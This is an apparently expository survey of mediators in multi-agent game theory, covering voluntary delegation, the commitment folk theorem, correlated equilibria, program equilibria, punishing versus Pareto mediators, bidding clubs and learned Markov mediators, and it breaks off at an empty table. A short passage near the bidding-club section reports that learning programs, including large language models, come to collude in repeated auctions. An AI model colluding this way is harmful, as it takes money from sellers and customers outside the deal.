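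Traffic is a natural application, because drivers can choose their own route or let a navigation system choose it. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz (2007) study mediators that choose routes for the agents who delegate to them. They compare mediators with different amounts of information, since a better-informed mediator could respond to more than which agents have delegated. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz look for outcomes where no group of agents can deviate together in a way that benefits every member. Their main result is that one natural class of routing mediators can implement fair and efficient outcomes in a very wide class of games. These outcomes also meet a stricter condition, which rules out joint deviations that help some members of a group and hurt none.

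### Improving on an old equilibrium

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that requires no symmetry. If some combination of actions in a one-shot game gives every player a strictly higher payoff than a Nash equilibrium of that game, then with mediation the players can obtain the payoffs of that combination in a subgame perfect equilibrium. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium from every decision point onwards, including points that the players never reach, so it rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out.

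In their setup, the players also choose the mediator. Each proposes a plan and votes by approving any number of proposals, and the winning plan becomes available for the game. The proof uses a plan μ that plays a if everyone delegates. If only some delegate, μ plays each delegating player's part of s*. Each player's strategy is to propose μ, approve only μ, delegate if μ wins, and play its own part of s* if another plan wins.

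The authors check this strategy by working backwards. If another plan has won, everyone else plays s*, and playing s* is a best response because s* is an equilibrium. If μ has won, everyone else delegates. A player that doesn't delegate then faces the others' parts of s* and can get at most its payoff under s*, which is lower than the payoff under a that it gets by delegating. At the voting stage, each player foresees that μ leads to a and any other plan leads to s*, so each prefers to approve only μ. For the same reason, each player wants μ among the proposals.

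One of their four test games shows the theorem at work between unequal players. An investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, whose business multiplies it by four, and the partner decides whether to share the returns:

| | Partner shares | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Investor adds money** | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| **Investor adds nothing** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

Keeping the returns is dominant for the partner. An investor who expects this adds nothing, and both end up with 4. Under the plan from the proof, the mediator adds money and shares the returns if both delegate. If only the partner delegates, the mediator keeps the returns, which limits the investor to 4. If only the investor delegates, it adds nothing, which limits the partner to 4. Both do better by delegating, since each then gets 10.

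The theorem requires a to improve on s* for every player, which rules out some optimal outcomes. In the example with two jobs of different size, the best outcome fails this requirement because the small job waits longer than in the base equilibrium. In the game with ten equal jobs, each single optimal assignment also fails it, since one player waits 1.1 hours on L instead of one hour on R. Only a lottery over the ten assignments benefits everyone, and the theorem as stated does not use lotteries. Tewolde and colleagues note that earlier results of this kind, known as folk theorems, are more powerful in games beyond standard social dilemmas.

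### The commitment folk theorem

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves one of these stronger results. It studies conditional commitments, in which a player binds itself to an action that depends on what the other has committed to, as when a shop promises to match any competitor's price. These commitments can be circular. If A commits to do whatever B does and B commits to do the opposite of what A does, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments. Kalai and colleagues construct a set of commitment devices that avoids this problem. A mediator's plan also avoids it, because the plan depends only on who has delegated.

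They prove that for any two-player game, there is a single commitment game whose equilibria produce every feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs. A pair of payoffs is feasible if the players can obtain it from some lottery over the outcomes of the base game. It is individually rational if each player gets at least its security level. The commitments are voluntary because each player can still play the game as originally defined.

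Unlike Tewolde and colleagues' theorem, this result requires neither a base equilibrium to fall back on nor an improvement on one. The threat against a player that departs from the agreement can also be harsher, since it may push that player down to its security level, which in some games is below its payoff in any equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues' theorem, however, covers more than two players and needs no threat worse than the base equilibrium. How much a mediator should harm agents that don't delegate is a separate design question.

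In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's security level is 0, so the theorem covers any lottery that gives each player at least 0 on average. These include mutual cooperation and the unequal split from the previous section, which gives A 3.25 and B 0.25. A minimal mediator can implement that split. If both players delegate, it has both cooperate three times in four and only B cooperate otherwise. If only one player delegates, it defects for that player.

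A mediator could favor A even more, up to the point where A averages 3.43 and B averages 0. B is then indifferent between delegating and leaving, so the equilibrium still holds. Voluntary commitments can thus sustain almost any division of the gains, and whoever writes the mediator's plan chooses which one.

### Recommending instead of acting

A weaker kind of mediator only gives advice. It draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player which action to take. If following the advice is a best response for every player when the others follow theirs, the result is a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974.

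Davis and colleagues explain that every correlated equilibrium corresponds to a mediated equilibrium. The mediator draws from the same distribution and plays the parts of whichever agents delegate to it. An agent that leaves gains nothing, because it must choose without seeing any advice, and in a correlated equilibrium even an agent that sees its advice can't do better than follow it.

The reverse does not hold, because a recommendation can change only what an agent believes about the others' moves, and those beliefs are irrelevant to an agent with a strictly dominant action. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent whose adviser recommends cooperation still does better by defecting. Similarly, in the ten jobs, any player told to use L would use R instead.

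Advice can achieve a great deal when no action is dominant. *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game* (Mitsche, Saad and Saia, 2013) analyzes a game named after a bar in Santa Fe. Many people each decide whether to go to the bar or stay at home. Staying at home costs 1. In the paper's version, the bar is unpleasant both when too empty and when too full.

In one game from the family they study, staying at home costs 1 and going to an empty bar costs 2.1. The cost of going falls steadily to 0 when 90% of people go, then climbs steeply to 1 when everyone does. Ideally, 90% would go and the rest would stay at home, for an average cost of 0.1. But each person at home could cut their own cost from 1 to 0 by going, so they would go too. Without an adviser, no equilibrium has an average cost below 1.

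The best adviser tells everyone to stay at home with probability 1/12. Otherwise it picks 90% of people at random and tells them to go. Someone told to go knows that the bar will be at its best, and goes. Someone told to stay cannot tell which case has occurred. The chance that everyone else is also at home is 10/21, in which case going would cost 2.1, and the chance that the bar is at its best is 11/21, in which case going would cost nothing. The expected cost of going is therefore 1, the same as staying, so following the advice is a best response. The average cost falls to 0.175.

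Mitsche and colleagues measure such gains with two ratios. The mediation value is the cost of the best Nash equilibrium divided by the cost under the best adviser, and is about 5.7 here. The enforcement value is the cost under the best adviser divided by the lowest possible cost, and is 1.75 here. As the ideal attendance approaches 100%, the mediation value in this family grows without limit, while the enforcement value approaches 2.

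In another family, where going to an empty bar is only slightly worse than staying at home, the enforcement value instead grows without limit and the mediation value approaches 2. The adviser has to more often tell everyone to stay at home, because an empty bar is less of a deterrent. If going to an empty bar is no worse than staying at home, advice does no better than the best Nash equilibrium.

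Mitsche and colleagues also cite a finding that bad advice can do harm. Even in a game with two players and two actions each, the worst correlated equilibrium can have twice the cost of the worst Nash equilibrium, and in larger games the ratio can be arbitrarily large.

A mediator that acts for its members could achieve the ideal average loss of 0.1 in a finite version of the game. It sends a random 90% to the bar when everyone delegates, but keeps all the others at home if anyone doesn't. That person loses 1 by staying home or about 2.1 by going to a nearly empty bar, compared with an expected 0.1 from delegating. The rule is fragile in a crowd of thousands, because one person who doesn't delegate would keep everyone else at home.

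### Programs that read each other

Agents can also make their cooperation conditional without a third party. In program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004, each player submits a computer program to play for it, and each program can read the other's source code before choosing an action. Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma, as described in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018), cooperates if the opponent's program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise.

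If B submits this program, A gets 2 by submitting the same one and at most 0 by submitting any other, because B's program then defects. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, for the same reason as in the mediated game. Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, which according to *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* covers individually rational outcomes in which the players randomize independently. Kalai and colleagues' theorem also covers outcomes in which the players' moves are correlated.

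Testing for an exact copy is a serious practical weakness, because two programs that always make the same choices but differ by one space in their code will defect against each other. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" for this reason. They study programs that run the opponent's program and respond to what it does, so opponents that act the same get the same treatment.

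Agents that use a mediator do not need matching code, because delegating is the same action for all of them however their own policies work. They also do not need to reveal how they make decisions. Some programs read their opponent's source code, and a LOLA agent reads its opponent's parameters, but a minimal mediator in a one-shot game needs only the list of agents that have delegated. However, the agents have to trust the mediator to follow its announced plan.

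## How a mediator treats agents that stay out

Whether everyone delegates depends on what happens to an agent that doesn't. The proofs in the previous section could use any sufficiently harsh threat, because in equilibrium every agent delegates and the mediator never has to act on it. But agents that are still learning frequently stay out, often just because they are exploring. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares a mediator that punishes agents that stay out with one that only tries to benefit those that delegate.

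### Two rules for an incomplete coalition

In their version of a mediated game, every agent submits an action from the base game and says whether it will delegate. The mediator sees every submission before it moves, so it can respond to the actions of agents that stay out. Monderer and Tennenholtz's mediator knows only which agents have delegated.

Let s be the submitted actions, D the coalition and u_i the payoff of agent i. The mediator replaces s with a new combination s′, in which the outsiders' actions must stay as they were. The punishing mediator chooses s′ to

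- maximize the sum of u_i(s′) over all agents, if everyone delegates
- minimize the sum of u_i(s′) over the outsiders, if anyone stays out.

The Pareto mediator chooses s′ to

- maximize the sum of u_i(s′) over the members of D, subject to u_i(s′) ≥ u_i(s) for every member.

The mediator acts only if at least two agents delegate. The submitted actions always satisfy the constraint, so the mediator can keep them if it finds nothing better. The rule does not include outsiders' payoffs. The punishing mediator, by contrast, ignores the actions its members submitted and may leave them worse off than if nobody had delegated.

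### The submitted action as a threat

In McAleer and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. The punishing mediator behaves like the one in the previous section, cooperating for both players if both delegate and defecting for a player that delegates alone. Punishing the player that stays out doesn't lower the delegating player's payoff, because defecting is also the delegating player's best move.

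The Pareto mediator leaves the game unchanged unless both players delegate. If both do, the outcome depends on what they submitted:

| | B submits "cooperate" | B submits "defect" |
|---|---|---|
| **A submits "cooperate"** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A submits "defect"** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Only the bottom right cell differs from the base game. If both players submit defection, each would get 1, so the mediator switches to mutual cooperation, the only other outcome that gives both players at least 1. If only one player submits defection, the mediator leaves the outcome unchanged, because no other outcome gives the defector 3.

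If B delegates and submits "defect", A gets 2 by doing the same, 1 by defecting without delegating, and 0 by cooperating, with or without delegating. Both players delegating and submitting "defect" is therefore an equilibrium. It is also a strong equilibrium, since no outcome gives both players more than 2.

The players thus end up cooperating when both submit "defect". Neither defection is carried out, but submitting it guarantees a player a minimum payoff. A player that submits "cooperate" against a defector has no such guarantee, and the mediator lets it end up with 0. The submitted actions work like the fallback in a negotiation, where each side does better if a breakdown would hurt the other.

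### What the two propositions establish

McAleer and colleagues prove in their first proposition that delegating to the Pareto mediator is weakly dominant in two-player games. The proof compares playing an action alone with delegating the same action. If the other player has not delegated, the mediator does nothing and the payoff is the same. If the other player has delegated, the constraint guarantees at least the payoff from the submitted actions. Delegating is therefore never worse, but in a zero-sum game it makes no difference, because the mediator can't raise one player's payoff without lowering the other's.

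The second proposition is more ambitious. McAleer and colleagues claim that any pure equilibrium (one without randomization) in which both players delegate has at least as high a total payoff as any pure equilibrium of the base game. The following game, which is not in their paper, is a counterexample:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 6, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **A2** | 0, 2 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
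| **A3** | 1, 10 | 0, 0 | 11, 1 |

The base game has an equilibrium at A2 and B2, with a total payoff of 10. If both players delegate and submit A1 and B1, the mediator keeps those actions, with a total payoff of 8, because no other outcome gives A at least 6 and B at least 2.

Neither player gains by changing its submission or by playing alone, so the outcome with a total of 8 is an equilibrium. The base game has a better one. If A submits A2, the fallback becomes 0 for A and 2 for B. The mediator then picks the outcome with the highest total that gives each player at least its fallback, which is 1 for A and 10 for B. If A submits A3, it also gets 1. If B submits B2 or B3, the fallback is 0 for both, and the mediator picks 11 for A and 1 for B.

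The published proof assumes that if the old equilibrium is better for both players than the submitted actions, the mediator will choose something at least as good for both as that equilibrium. But the mediator only has to improve on the submitted actions. Within that limit it maximizes the players' total payoff, and the highest total may give nearly all the gain to one player and leave the other worse off than in the old equilibrium.

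A player in this game can also gain by making a threat. If both players delegate and submit A2 and B2, they get 5 each. A can instead submit A1, which would leave both with 0 if the mediator did nothing. That lowers B's fallback from 5 to 0 and allows the mediator to pick the outcome with 11 for A and 1 for B. If it does, A gains 6 and B loses 4, but the mediator still keeps its promise that no member ends up below its fallback.

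### Free-riding on a Pareto mediator

McAleer and colleagues note that with more than two players, staying out can sometimes weakly dominate delegating to the Pareto mediator. The public good game from the first section, with three agents and a factor of 2, shows how an agent can gain by staying out. Two agents delegate and submit "keep back", and the third stays out and keeps its unit. If the mediator played the submitted actions, all three agents would get 0. It contributes for both members instead, because that gives each of them 1/3, and the outsider gets 4/3. The outsider would get only 1 if it joined.

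Neither member wants to leave, because a mediator with a single member does nothing and everyone's payoff would return to 0. The arrangement is therefore an equilibrium, with a welfare of 2 instead of the possible 3. McAleer and colleagues do not discuss this game; the calculation applies their rule to the payoffs given by Ivanov and colleagues. Ivanov and colleagues found the same free-riding with a mediator that maximizes the coalition's welfare without any constraint.

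The two designs treat the outsider very differently:

| Mediator | Each of two members gets | Outsider gets | Outsider would get by joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Punishing** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Pareto** | 1/3 | 4/3 | 1 |

The punishing mediator withholds both members' units, which makes joining worthwhile for the outsider, but each member loses the 1/3 it could have had. Ivanov and colleagues' encouragement constraint instead limits what the outsider can get without minimizing it.

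Under the Pareto mediator, an agent can still free-ride when the others submit "contribute". If all three agents delegate and two of them submit "contribute", the third can submit "keep back". Its fallback is then 4/3, so the mediator cannot make it contribute, even though it has joined the coalition.

### Experiments with learning agents

McAleer and colleagues argue that how a mediator performs while agents are still learning matters more than its equilibria. They tested this in 2021 in four kinds of game. In the first three, each agent usually chose the action that had brought the highest reward so far and occasionally tried one at random, less often over time.

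The first games had random payoffs between 0 and 1. With two players and two actions, the punishing mediator could match the Pareto mediator's total payoff. It did progressively worse as the number of players or actions rose, and very few agents delegated to it in games with many actions.

In the matching game, each agent names a partner, and two agents who name each other both receive a reward, though the two rewards may differ. The Pareto mediator paired up delegating agents who had no match. The punishing mediator broke up matches between delegating agents and outsiders, so both partners lost their reward. The Pareto mediator produced much higher rewards than the punishing mediator or no mediator. Its advantage grew with the number of agents, since a match is harder to find in a larger group.

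The restaurant game used Yelp reviews from Massachusetts. McAleer and colleagues built a recommender system to predict how much each user with at least five reviews would like each restaurant. The game had 300 restaurants, each with room for 1 to 10 diners. If too many people chose the same restaurant, a random selection of them got in and the rest were left without a restaurant.

The Pareto mediator left outsiders' reservations alone and assigned its members to the remaining places, never to a restaurant with a lower predicted rating than the one they had asked for. If anyone stayed out, the punishing mediator sent all its members to a restaurant that an outsider had chosen. If nine members join one outsider at a restaurant with room for two, each of the ten has a one-in-five chance of a meal, even if other restaurants have empty places. If there are several outsiders, those who chose other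 restaurants escape punishment and find them emptier.

When the predicted ratings matched the diners' real preferences, the Pareto mediator did better than both the punishing mediator and the game with no mediator. It also did almost as well as a central planner that assigned everyone to a restaurant regardless of their wishes.

In a second version, each diner's enjoyment also depended on a larger private component that the recommender could not see. For example, a diner might get 1.1 from restaurant X and 2.1 from restaurant Y, while the recommender predicts 0.9 for X and 0.6 for Y. The planner may send this diner to X. The Pareto mediator may too, even if the diner asked for Y, because its guarantee relies on the same wrong predictions. With the Pareto mediator, though, the diner can stop delegating and go to Y. The Pareto mediator still produced more total enjoyment than the punishing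 mediator or the game without a mediator, and much more than the planner.

Poor information does less harm in a mediator than in a planner because agents can leave the mediator. An agent can learn whether to delegate by comparing its own payoffs with and without delegation, and it doesn't need a model of the mediator's mistakes. Agents that lose by delegating learn to stay out, so a mediator with poor information loses members and the outcome moves back towards that of the base game. A planner with the same information keeps making the same mistakes for everyone.

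The last experiment used Cleanup, a grid world in which two agents eat apples. The apples stop growing if nobody cleans waste out of a river, but cleaning earns no reward. Agents can also fire a beam that lowers the other's reward. At the start of each episode, each agent could delegate all its moves in that episode to the mediator. If both delegated, either mediator used a policy trained beforehand to maximize their combined reward. If only one did, the Pareto mediator let both agents play for themselves, while the punishing mediator used a policy trained to minimize the reward of the agent that stayed out.

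Agents learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator every time, and both the average reward and the lower of the two agents' rewards were much higher than without a mediator. Agents never learned to delegate to the punishing mediator. Their average reward was similar to that in the original game, but the lower of the two rewards fell well below it.

### Why exploration makes punishment costly

A simplified two-agent case shows how the two designs affect learning. Suppose each agent gets 1 without a mediator, 2 if both delegate, and 0 if the mediator uses one agent to punish the other. Let q be the probability that the partner delegates.

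With the punishing mediator, an agent gets 2q on average by delegating and 1 − q by staying out, so delegating is better only if q is above 1/3. If few agents delegate at first, they learn not to delegate, and q falls further. With the Pareto mediator, an agent gets 1 + q on average by delegating and 1 by staying out, so delegating is better at any q above 0.

Full delegation is rarer in larger groups. If ten agents each delegate 90% of the time, all of them delegate in 35% of rounds, and the punishing mediator punishes someone in the other 65%. With 25 agents, full delegation happens in 7% of rounds. Agents therefore mostly experience the punishment and rarely the outcome it is supposed to protect.

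The comparison is somewhat unfair to threats in general, because McAleer and colleagues tested only the harshest one. The theorem by Tewolde and colleagues in the previous section requires no threat worse than an equilibrium of the base game, which would hurt the coalition less. The experiments also provide little evidence about free-riding. Cleanup is the only one of the four games built around a public good, and with two agents, no outsider can benefit from a coalition of others. The Pareto mediator in Cleanup also played the cooperative policy without checking each agent's payoff against a fallback, and that policy happened to benefit both agents.

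### Later work on improving a fallback

Tewolde and colleagues cite the Pareto mediator, but in their own experiments players submit no fallback action, and the mediators respond only to which players have delegated. The closest parallel is research on safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer developed for people who delegate a game to representatives. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines one as a change to the players' programs that leaves every player at least as well off as under the original programs, whatever those programs are.

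Renegotiation is one way to build such an improvement. Each player submits a program with some default behavior. If the defaults would lead to an inefficient outcome, and both programs can renegotiate, they move to an outcome that is better for at least one player and worse for none. This is close to what the Pareto mediator does for two delegating players, but without a third party. It also offers the same kind of guarantee, which compares the result only with the defaults. A player that chooses a more aggressive default because renegotiation is available may still leave the other worse off than it would have been without renegotiation.

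*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for safe improvements through commitments that others can verify afterward. It assumes that removing a strictly dominated action from a game does not change how people play the rest. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) continues this research.

### People outside the game

The Pareto mediator is not designed to harm outsiders, but its rule can leave them worse off. In the matching game, suppose A has delegated and is matched with C, an outsider, for a reward of 0.4. If A could get 0.6 with B, who has also delegated and is unmatched, the rule pairs A with B and leaves C with nothing. McAleer and colleagues' simulated mediator avoided this by pairing only unmatched agents. Under the rule itself, C could protect its payoff by delegating.

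*Bidding Clubs* (Leyton-Brown, Shoham and Tennenholtz, 2000) describes arrangements much like mediators, in which bidders report their valuations to a coordinator that then bids for them. The coordinator is software that follows rules known to all members. Bidders are free to decline, but people who are not players do not have that option. A seller, for example, depends on the bids but makes no move once bidding starts.

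In the second-price auction from the first section, suppose two club members value the item at 10 and 8, and the highest valuation outside the club is 5. Without the club, the first member wins and pays the seller 8. With the club, the coordinator enters only that member, who wins and pays the seller 5, then pays the remaining 3 to the coordinator. The winner's total payment is still 8, so it has no new reason to lie about its valuation. In a scheme that Graham and Marshall described in 1987, the coordinator pays its members in advance what it expects to collect this way.

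Clubs can help bidders who know nothing about them. In a first-price auction with six bidders whose valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, each bids 5/6 of its valuation in equilibrium, compared with 3/4 when there are four bidders. If a club of three enters only one member, the other bidders see four participants and lower their bids too, so the seller receives less whoever wins.

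Leyton-Brown, Tennenholtz and colleagues, in *Collusion in Unrepeated, First-Price Auctions with an Uncertain Number of Participants*, extended the analysis to bidders who know that clubs may exist. In one of their examples, a member of a club of three values the item at 0.9 and wins. The money moves as follows:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Winner pays the club | 0.7649 |
| Club pays the seller | 0.7032 |
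| Club pays its three members | 0.0300 |
| Coordinator keeps | 0.0317 |

The club gains the 0.0617 that does not reach the seller. Leyton-Brown and colleagues prove that clubs lower the seller's expected revenue and leave bidders outside them neither better nor worse off. If a bidder declines an invitation, the coordinator enters all the other members separately. The larger number of participants leads bidders outside the club to bid more, so the bidder who declined does worse than if they had accepted.

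Such a club meets the standards used so far. Its members join voluntarily, report honestly and never regret joining, and the item still goes to whoever values it most. But the seller is worse off, which no one can detect by checking only the members' payoffs.

Here the seller's loss is someone else's gain, but a coalition can also lower the total payoff. Suppose the two players in McAleer and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma are shops, and cooperating means keeping prices high. A mediator that moves them from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises their combined payoff from 2 to 4. If their customers lose 3 as a result, the total for shops and customers falls by 1.

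Bachrach, Zadimoghaddam and Key (2011) define collusion as an agreement to limit competition by manipulation or fraud for an unfair advantage. Their examples include price fixing and limits on production or bids, and they note that many forms are illegal. Leyton-Brown, Shoham and Tennenholtz did not address whether bidding clubs are legal because they considered the question beyond their expertise. In their own work on mediators and other mechanisms, Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation can reduce overall welfare when the cooperating agents disregard everyone else's interests.

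Bidding programs can also learn to collude without a mediator. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which two simple learning programs came to collude in repeated first-price auctions. In simulations with three bidders, *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022) found collusion in first-price auctions more often when the programs gave more weight to future rewards. In second-price auctions, the same programs settled on the competitive equilibrium. A seller worried about learning algorithms might therefore prefer a second-price auction. If the concern is bidding clubs, the seller might prefer a first-price auction, because Leyton-Brown and colleagues find that organized collusion is simpler and harder to disrupt in second-price auctions.

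## Training a mediator alongside the agents

The mediators described so far follow plans worked out in advance, which requires knowing the payoffs or at least having trained the mediator's policies before the agents meet it. In a long game, nobody may know the best joint behavior, let alone how much the mediator should hold back when an agent stays out. Ivanov and colleagues therefore train a mediator for Markov games, the Markov mediator, alongside the agents. It learns how to act for its members while the agents learn whether to delegate to it.

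### The agents' new action

Each agent keeps its own policy network and critic, and its policy gets one more action, "delegate". When an agent delegates, the mediator picks the agent's move, and the agent learns from the resulting reward as it would from any other. The method's only assumption about the agents' learning rule is that it makes beneficial actions more probable.

The commitment window k sets how long one act of delegation lasts. With k = 1, agents choose afresh at every step. With a larger k they can delegate only at every k-th step, and the mediator then acts for them until the next opportunity. An agent that delegates for k steps treats them as one long action, and its update uses

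δ = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^{k−1}r_{t+k−1} + γ^k V(o_{t+k}) − V(o_t),

where t is the step at which it delegated. It does not train on the steps in between, because the moves were not its own. It also needs the current time step as an input, so that it can tell when delegation is available.

### The mediator's two networks

A large group has too many coalitions and joint actions for the mediator to learn each one separately. Ivanov and colleagues therefore give the policy network the coalition as an input, so one network covers every coalition. They also factorize the policy, so the mediator draws each member's action separately. The mediator runs the network once for each member i, with i's observation, the coalition C and i's index as inputs, and the network returns the probabilities π_i(a | o_i, C) of i's actions.

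The critic receives the coalition and all the agents' observations, and estimates a value V_j(C) for every agent j, whether or not j has delegated. Since the coalition is an input, the critic can also evaluate coalitions that did not form. Suppose A and B have delegated and D has not. The critic can estimate what B would get by staying out if the input coalition is changed to {A}, and what D would get by joining if it is changed to {A, B, D}. The constraints below depend on these counterfactual estimates, which are likely to be inaccurate for coalitions that rarely formed during training.

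In the one-shot public good game, Ivanov and colleagues simplify both of the mediator's networks. The critic receives only the fraction of agents that have delegated, and the policy is the same for every member. This builds the game's symmetry into the mediator, so it doesn't have to learn it.

### The naive mediator

The simplest objective ignores whether anyone wants to delegate. For every coalition C that contains agent i, the naive mediator chooses i's policy to

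maximize the sum of V_j(C) over all members j of C.

Let δ_j = r_j + γV_j(C′) − V_j(C) be the critic's error for agent j, where C′ is the coalition at the next step. The mediator minimizes the loss

L_i = −E[(sum of δ_j over members j) × log π_i(a_i | o_i, C)].

This is the policy-gradient rule from the first section with the members' errors added together. A move for agent i becomes more probable if the coalition as a whole did better than the critic predicted.

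This is enough in the prisoner's dilemma. Over 50 training runs, the two agents learned to delegate with average probabilities of 0.960 and 0.967. The mediator cooperated on each agent's behalf with probability 0.979 when both had delegated, and with probability of about 0.01 when only one had. It learned the plan from the third section on its own because defecting is the best move for a lone member and also deters the other agent from staying out.

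### The same comparison made twice

Other games do not have this convenient property, so Ivanov and colleagues add two constraints. The incentive-compatibility constraint requires, for every agent i and averaged over the coalitions C that contain i,

V_i(C) ≥ V_i(C without i).

The encouragement constraint requires, averaged over the coalitions C that do not contain i,

V_i(C with i) ≥ V_i(C).

The averages run over the coalitions that the agents' current policies produce, because an agent has to choose before it knows which coalition will form. A mediator can always satisfy both constraints by copying what each agent would have done alone, but then delegating changes nothing.

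Both inequalities compare joining with staying out. They are the same condition, because the agents choose simultaneously and the others' choices have the same distribution whatever i does. But the training procedure applies them to different samples and corrects violations differently. When i has delegated, the mediator controls i's move and can raise i's payoff. When i has stayed out, the mediator controls only the other members' moves and can use them to lower i's payoff.

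### Constraints as changing weights

The method of Lagrange multipliers turns a constraint into a penalty whose size adjusts during training. Let λ_i ≥ 0 be the multiplier for agent i's incentive-compatibility constraint and μ_j ≥ 0 the multiplier for outsider j's encouragement constraint. The loss of the constrained mediator is

L_i = −E[(Σ_{j in C} δ_j + λ_i δ_i − Σ_{j not in C} μ_j δ_j) × log π_i(a_i | o_i, C)].

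The first term is the naive one. The second gives extra weight to the agent whose move the mediator is choosing. Ivanov and colleagues omit the other members' incentive-compatibility terms from this term, so that each part of the policy handles incentive compatibility only for the agent it acts for. The third term penalizes moves that benefit outsiders.

After each training step the multipliers change according to

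log λ_i ← log λ_i − α[V_i(C) − V_i(C without i)]

log μ_j ← log μ_j − α[V_j(C with j) − V_j(C)],

where α is a learning rate. If member i would do better outside, the first bracket is negative and λ_i grows. If outsider j would do better by joining, the second bracket is positive and μ_j shrinks. Updating the logarithms keeps both multipliers above zero. The changes are gradual. With the α of 0.001 used in the experiments, a violation of size 1 raises a multiplier by about 0.1% per update.

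Ivanov and colleagues point out that this loss is an ordinary policy gradient for a weighted sum of the agents' rewards, with weights that change over time. They criticized other methods for blending agents' rewards, but here only the mediator learns from the blend. Each agent still learns from its own reward and remains free not to use the mediator.

They also stress that the encouragement constraint only makes members cooperate less often when the coalition is incomplete, and does not punish outsiders. But the negative weight on outsiders' rewards still pushes the mediator to lower those rewards, as a punishing mediator's rule would. The difference is one of degree, since μ_j shrinks once staying out yields less reward than joining.

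### Three agents and a public good

The one-shot public good game with three agents and a factor of 2 shows why the encouragement constraint is necessary. The naive mediator contributes whenever at least two agents have delegated, which leads to the free-riding described in the previous section. The two agents that delegate get 1/3 each, and the third stays out because it gets 4/3 by doing so and would get only 1 by joining.

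Now let the mediator contribute for each of two members with probability p. The expected number of contributed units is 2p, so the outsider gets (2/3) × 2p = 4p/3. Joining would still give it 1. The two are equal when

4p/3 = 1, so p = 3/4.

Each of the two members then gets (2/3) × 2p − p = p/3. At p = 3/4 this is 1/4, which is less than the 1/3 they would get from a naive mediator but more than the 0 they would get by leaving. If p is above 3/4, the third agent prefers to free-ride. If p is below 3/4, it prefers to join, but a coalition of two earns less than it would at 3/4. The best constrained mediator therefore contributes nothing for a single member, contributes with probability 3/4 for each of two, and always contributes for three.

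The figure is 0.75 because the mediator is meant to serve incomplete coalitions well. If it never contributed for two members, full delegation would still be an equilibrium, and a firmer one. Ivanov and colleagues want the mediator to serve every coalition as well as it can, partly because agents that are still exploring can then discover the benefits of delegating without all having to delegate at once.

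They trained both mediators with groups of 3, 10 and 25 agents, and averaged each result over 10 runs. A score of 1 means that every agent contributes:

| | 3 agents, factor 2 | 10 agents, factor 2 | 25 agents, factor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Score without a mediator** | 0.012 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Score with the naive mediator** | 0.652 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| **Score with the constrained mediator** | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.817 |
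| **Rate of delegation, naive** | 0.658 | 0.159 | 0.121 |
| **Rate of delegation, constrained** | 0.916 | 0.961 | 0.933 |

With three agents and the naive mediator, two agents apparently learned to always delegate, while the third was a free-rider that never did. The score is close to the 2/3 that this arrangement would produce. If each agent instead delegated independently two-thirds of the time, the rate of delegation would be the same but the score would be only 0.59.

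The constrained mediator learned to contribute with probability 0.774 for two members and 0.996 for three. Ivanov and colleagues find it surprising that the two-member probability came so close to 0.75. The small excess is consistent with the constraint, which has to hold only on average. Suppose the mediator contributes for two members with probability p, and each of the other two agents delegates with probability q. Joining gains an agent 1 − 4p/3 if both others have delegated and p/3 if only one has. The average gain is zero when p = 3q/(6q − 2), which is 0.75 at q = 1 and 0.786 at the observed delegation rate of 0.916.

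### Larger groups

The naive mediator fails almost completely in the larger groups, which is worse than free-riding alone would explain. A contributed unit returns n/N to each agent, so it benefits a coalition of c members only if cn/N is greater than 1. In both larger games n/N is 1/5, so a coalition of six gains from contributing, a coalition of five breaks even, and smaller ones lose. If exactly six agents delegated and the rest stayed out, the score would be 0.6 with ten agents and 0.24 with 25.

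The break-even point may explain why such a coalition does not last. Each of six members gets 6/5 − 1 = 0.2. If one leaves, contributing and keeping back are equally good choices for the naive mediator to make for the remaining five. If it contributes with probability p, the agent that left gets p, so an agent gains by leaving whenever p exceeds 0.2. The observed delegation rates correspond to 1.6 agents out of ten and 3 out of 25, too few for the mediator to do anything useful.

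For the constrained mediator, the calculation with three agents extends to any group. An outsider facing a coalition of all the others gets (n/N)(N − 1)p, and joining gives it n − 1. The two are equal at

p = N(n − 1) / (n(N − 1)),

which is 0.56 for ten agents with a factor of 2 and 0.83 for 25 agents with a factor of 5. A single outsider among ten thus costs the group nearly half of the remaining members' contributions.

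With 25 agents that each delegate independently 93.3% of the time, the coalition is complete in only about 18% of rounds. The constrained mediator still scored 0.817 because it usually keeps contributing when a few agents are missing.

### Ten turns

Ivanov and colleagues also trained mediators in the ten-turn public good game from the first section, where agents can put in half of their holdings each turn. They tested groups of three with a factor of 2 and groups of ten with a factor of 5. The agents could delegate either turn by turn (k = 1) or once for the whole game (k = 10):

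| | 3 agents, k = 1 | 3 agents, k = 10 | 10 agents, k = 1 | 10 agents, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
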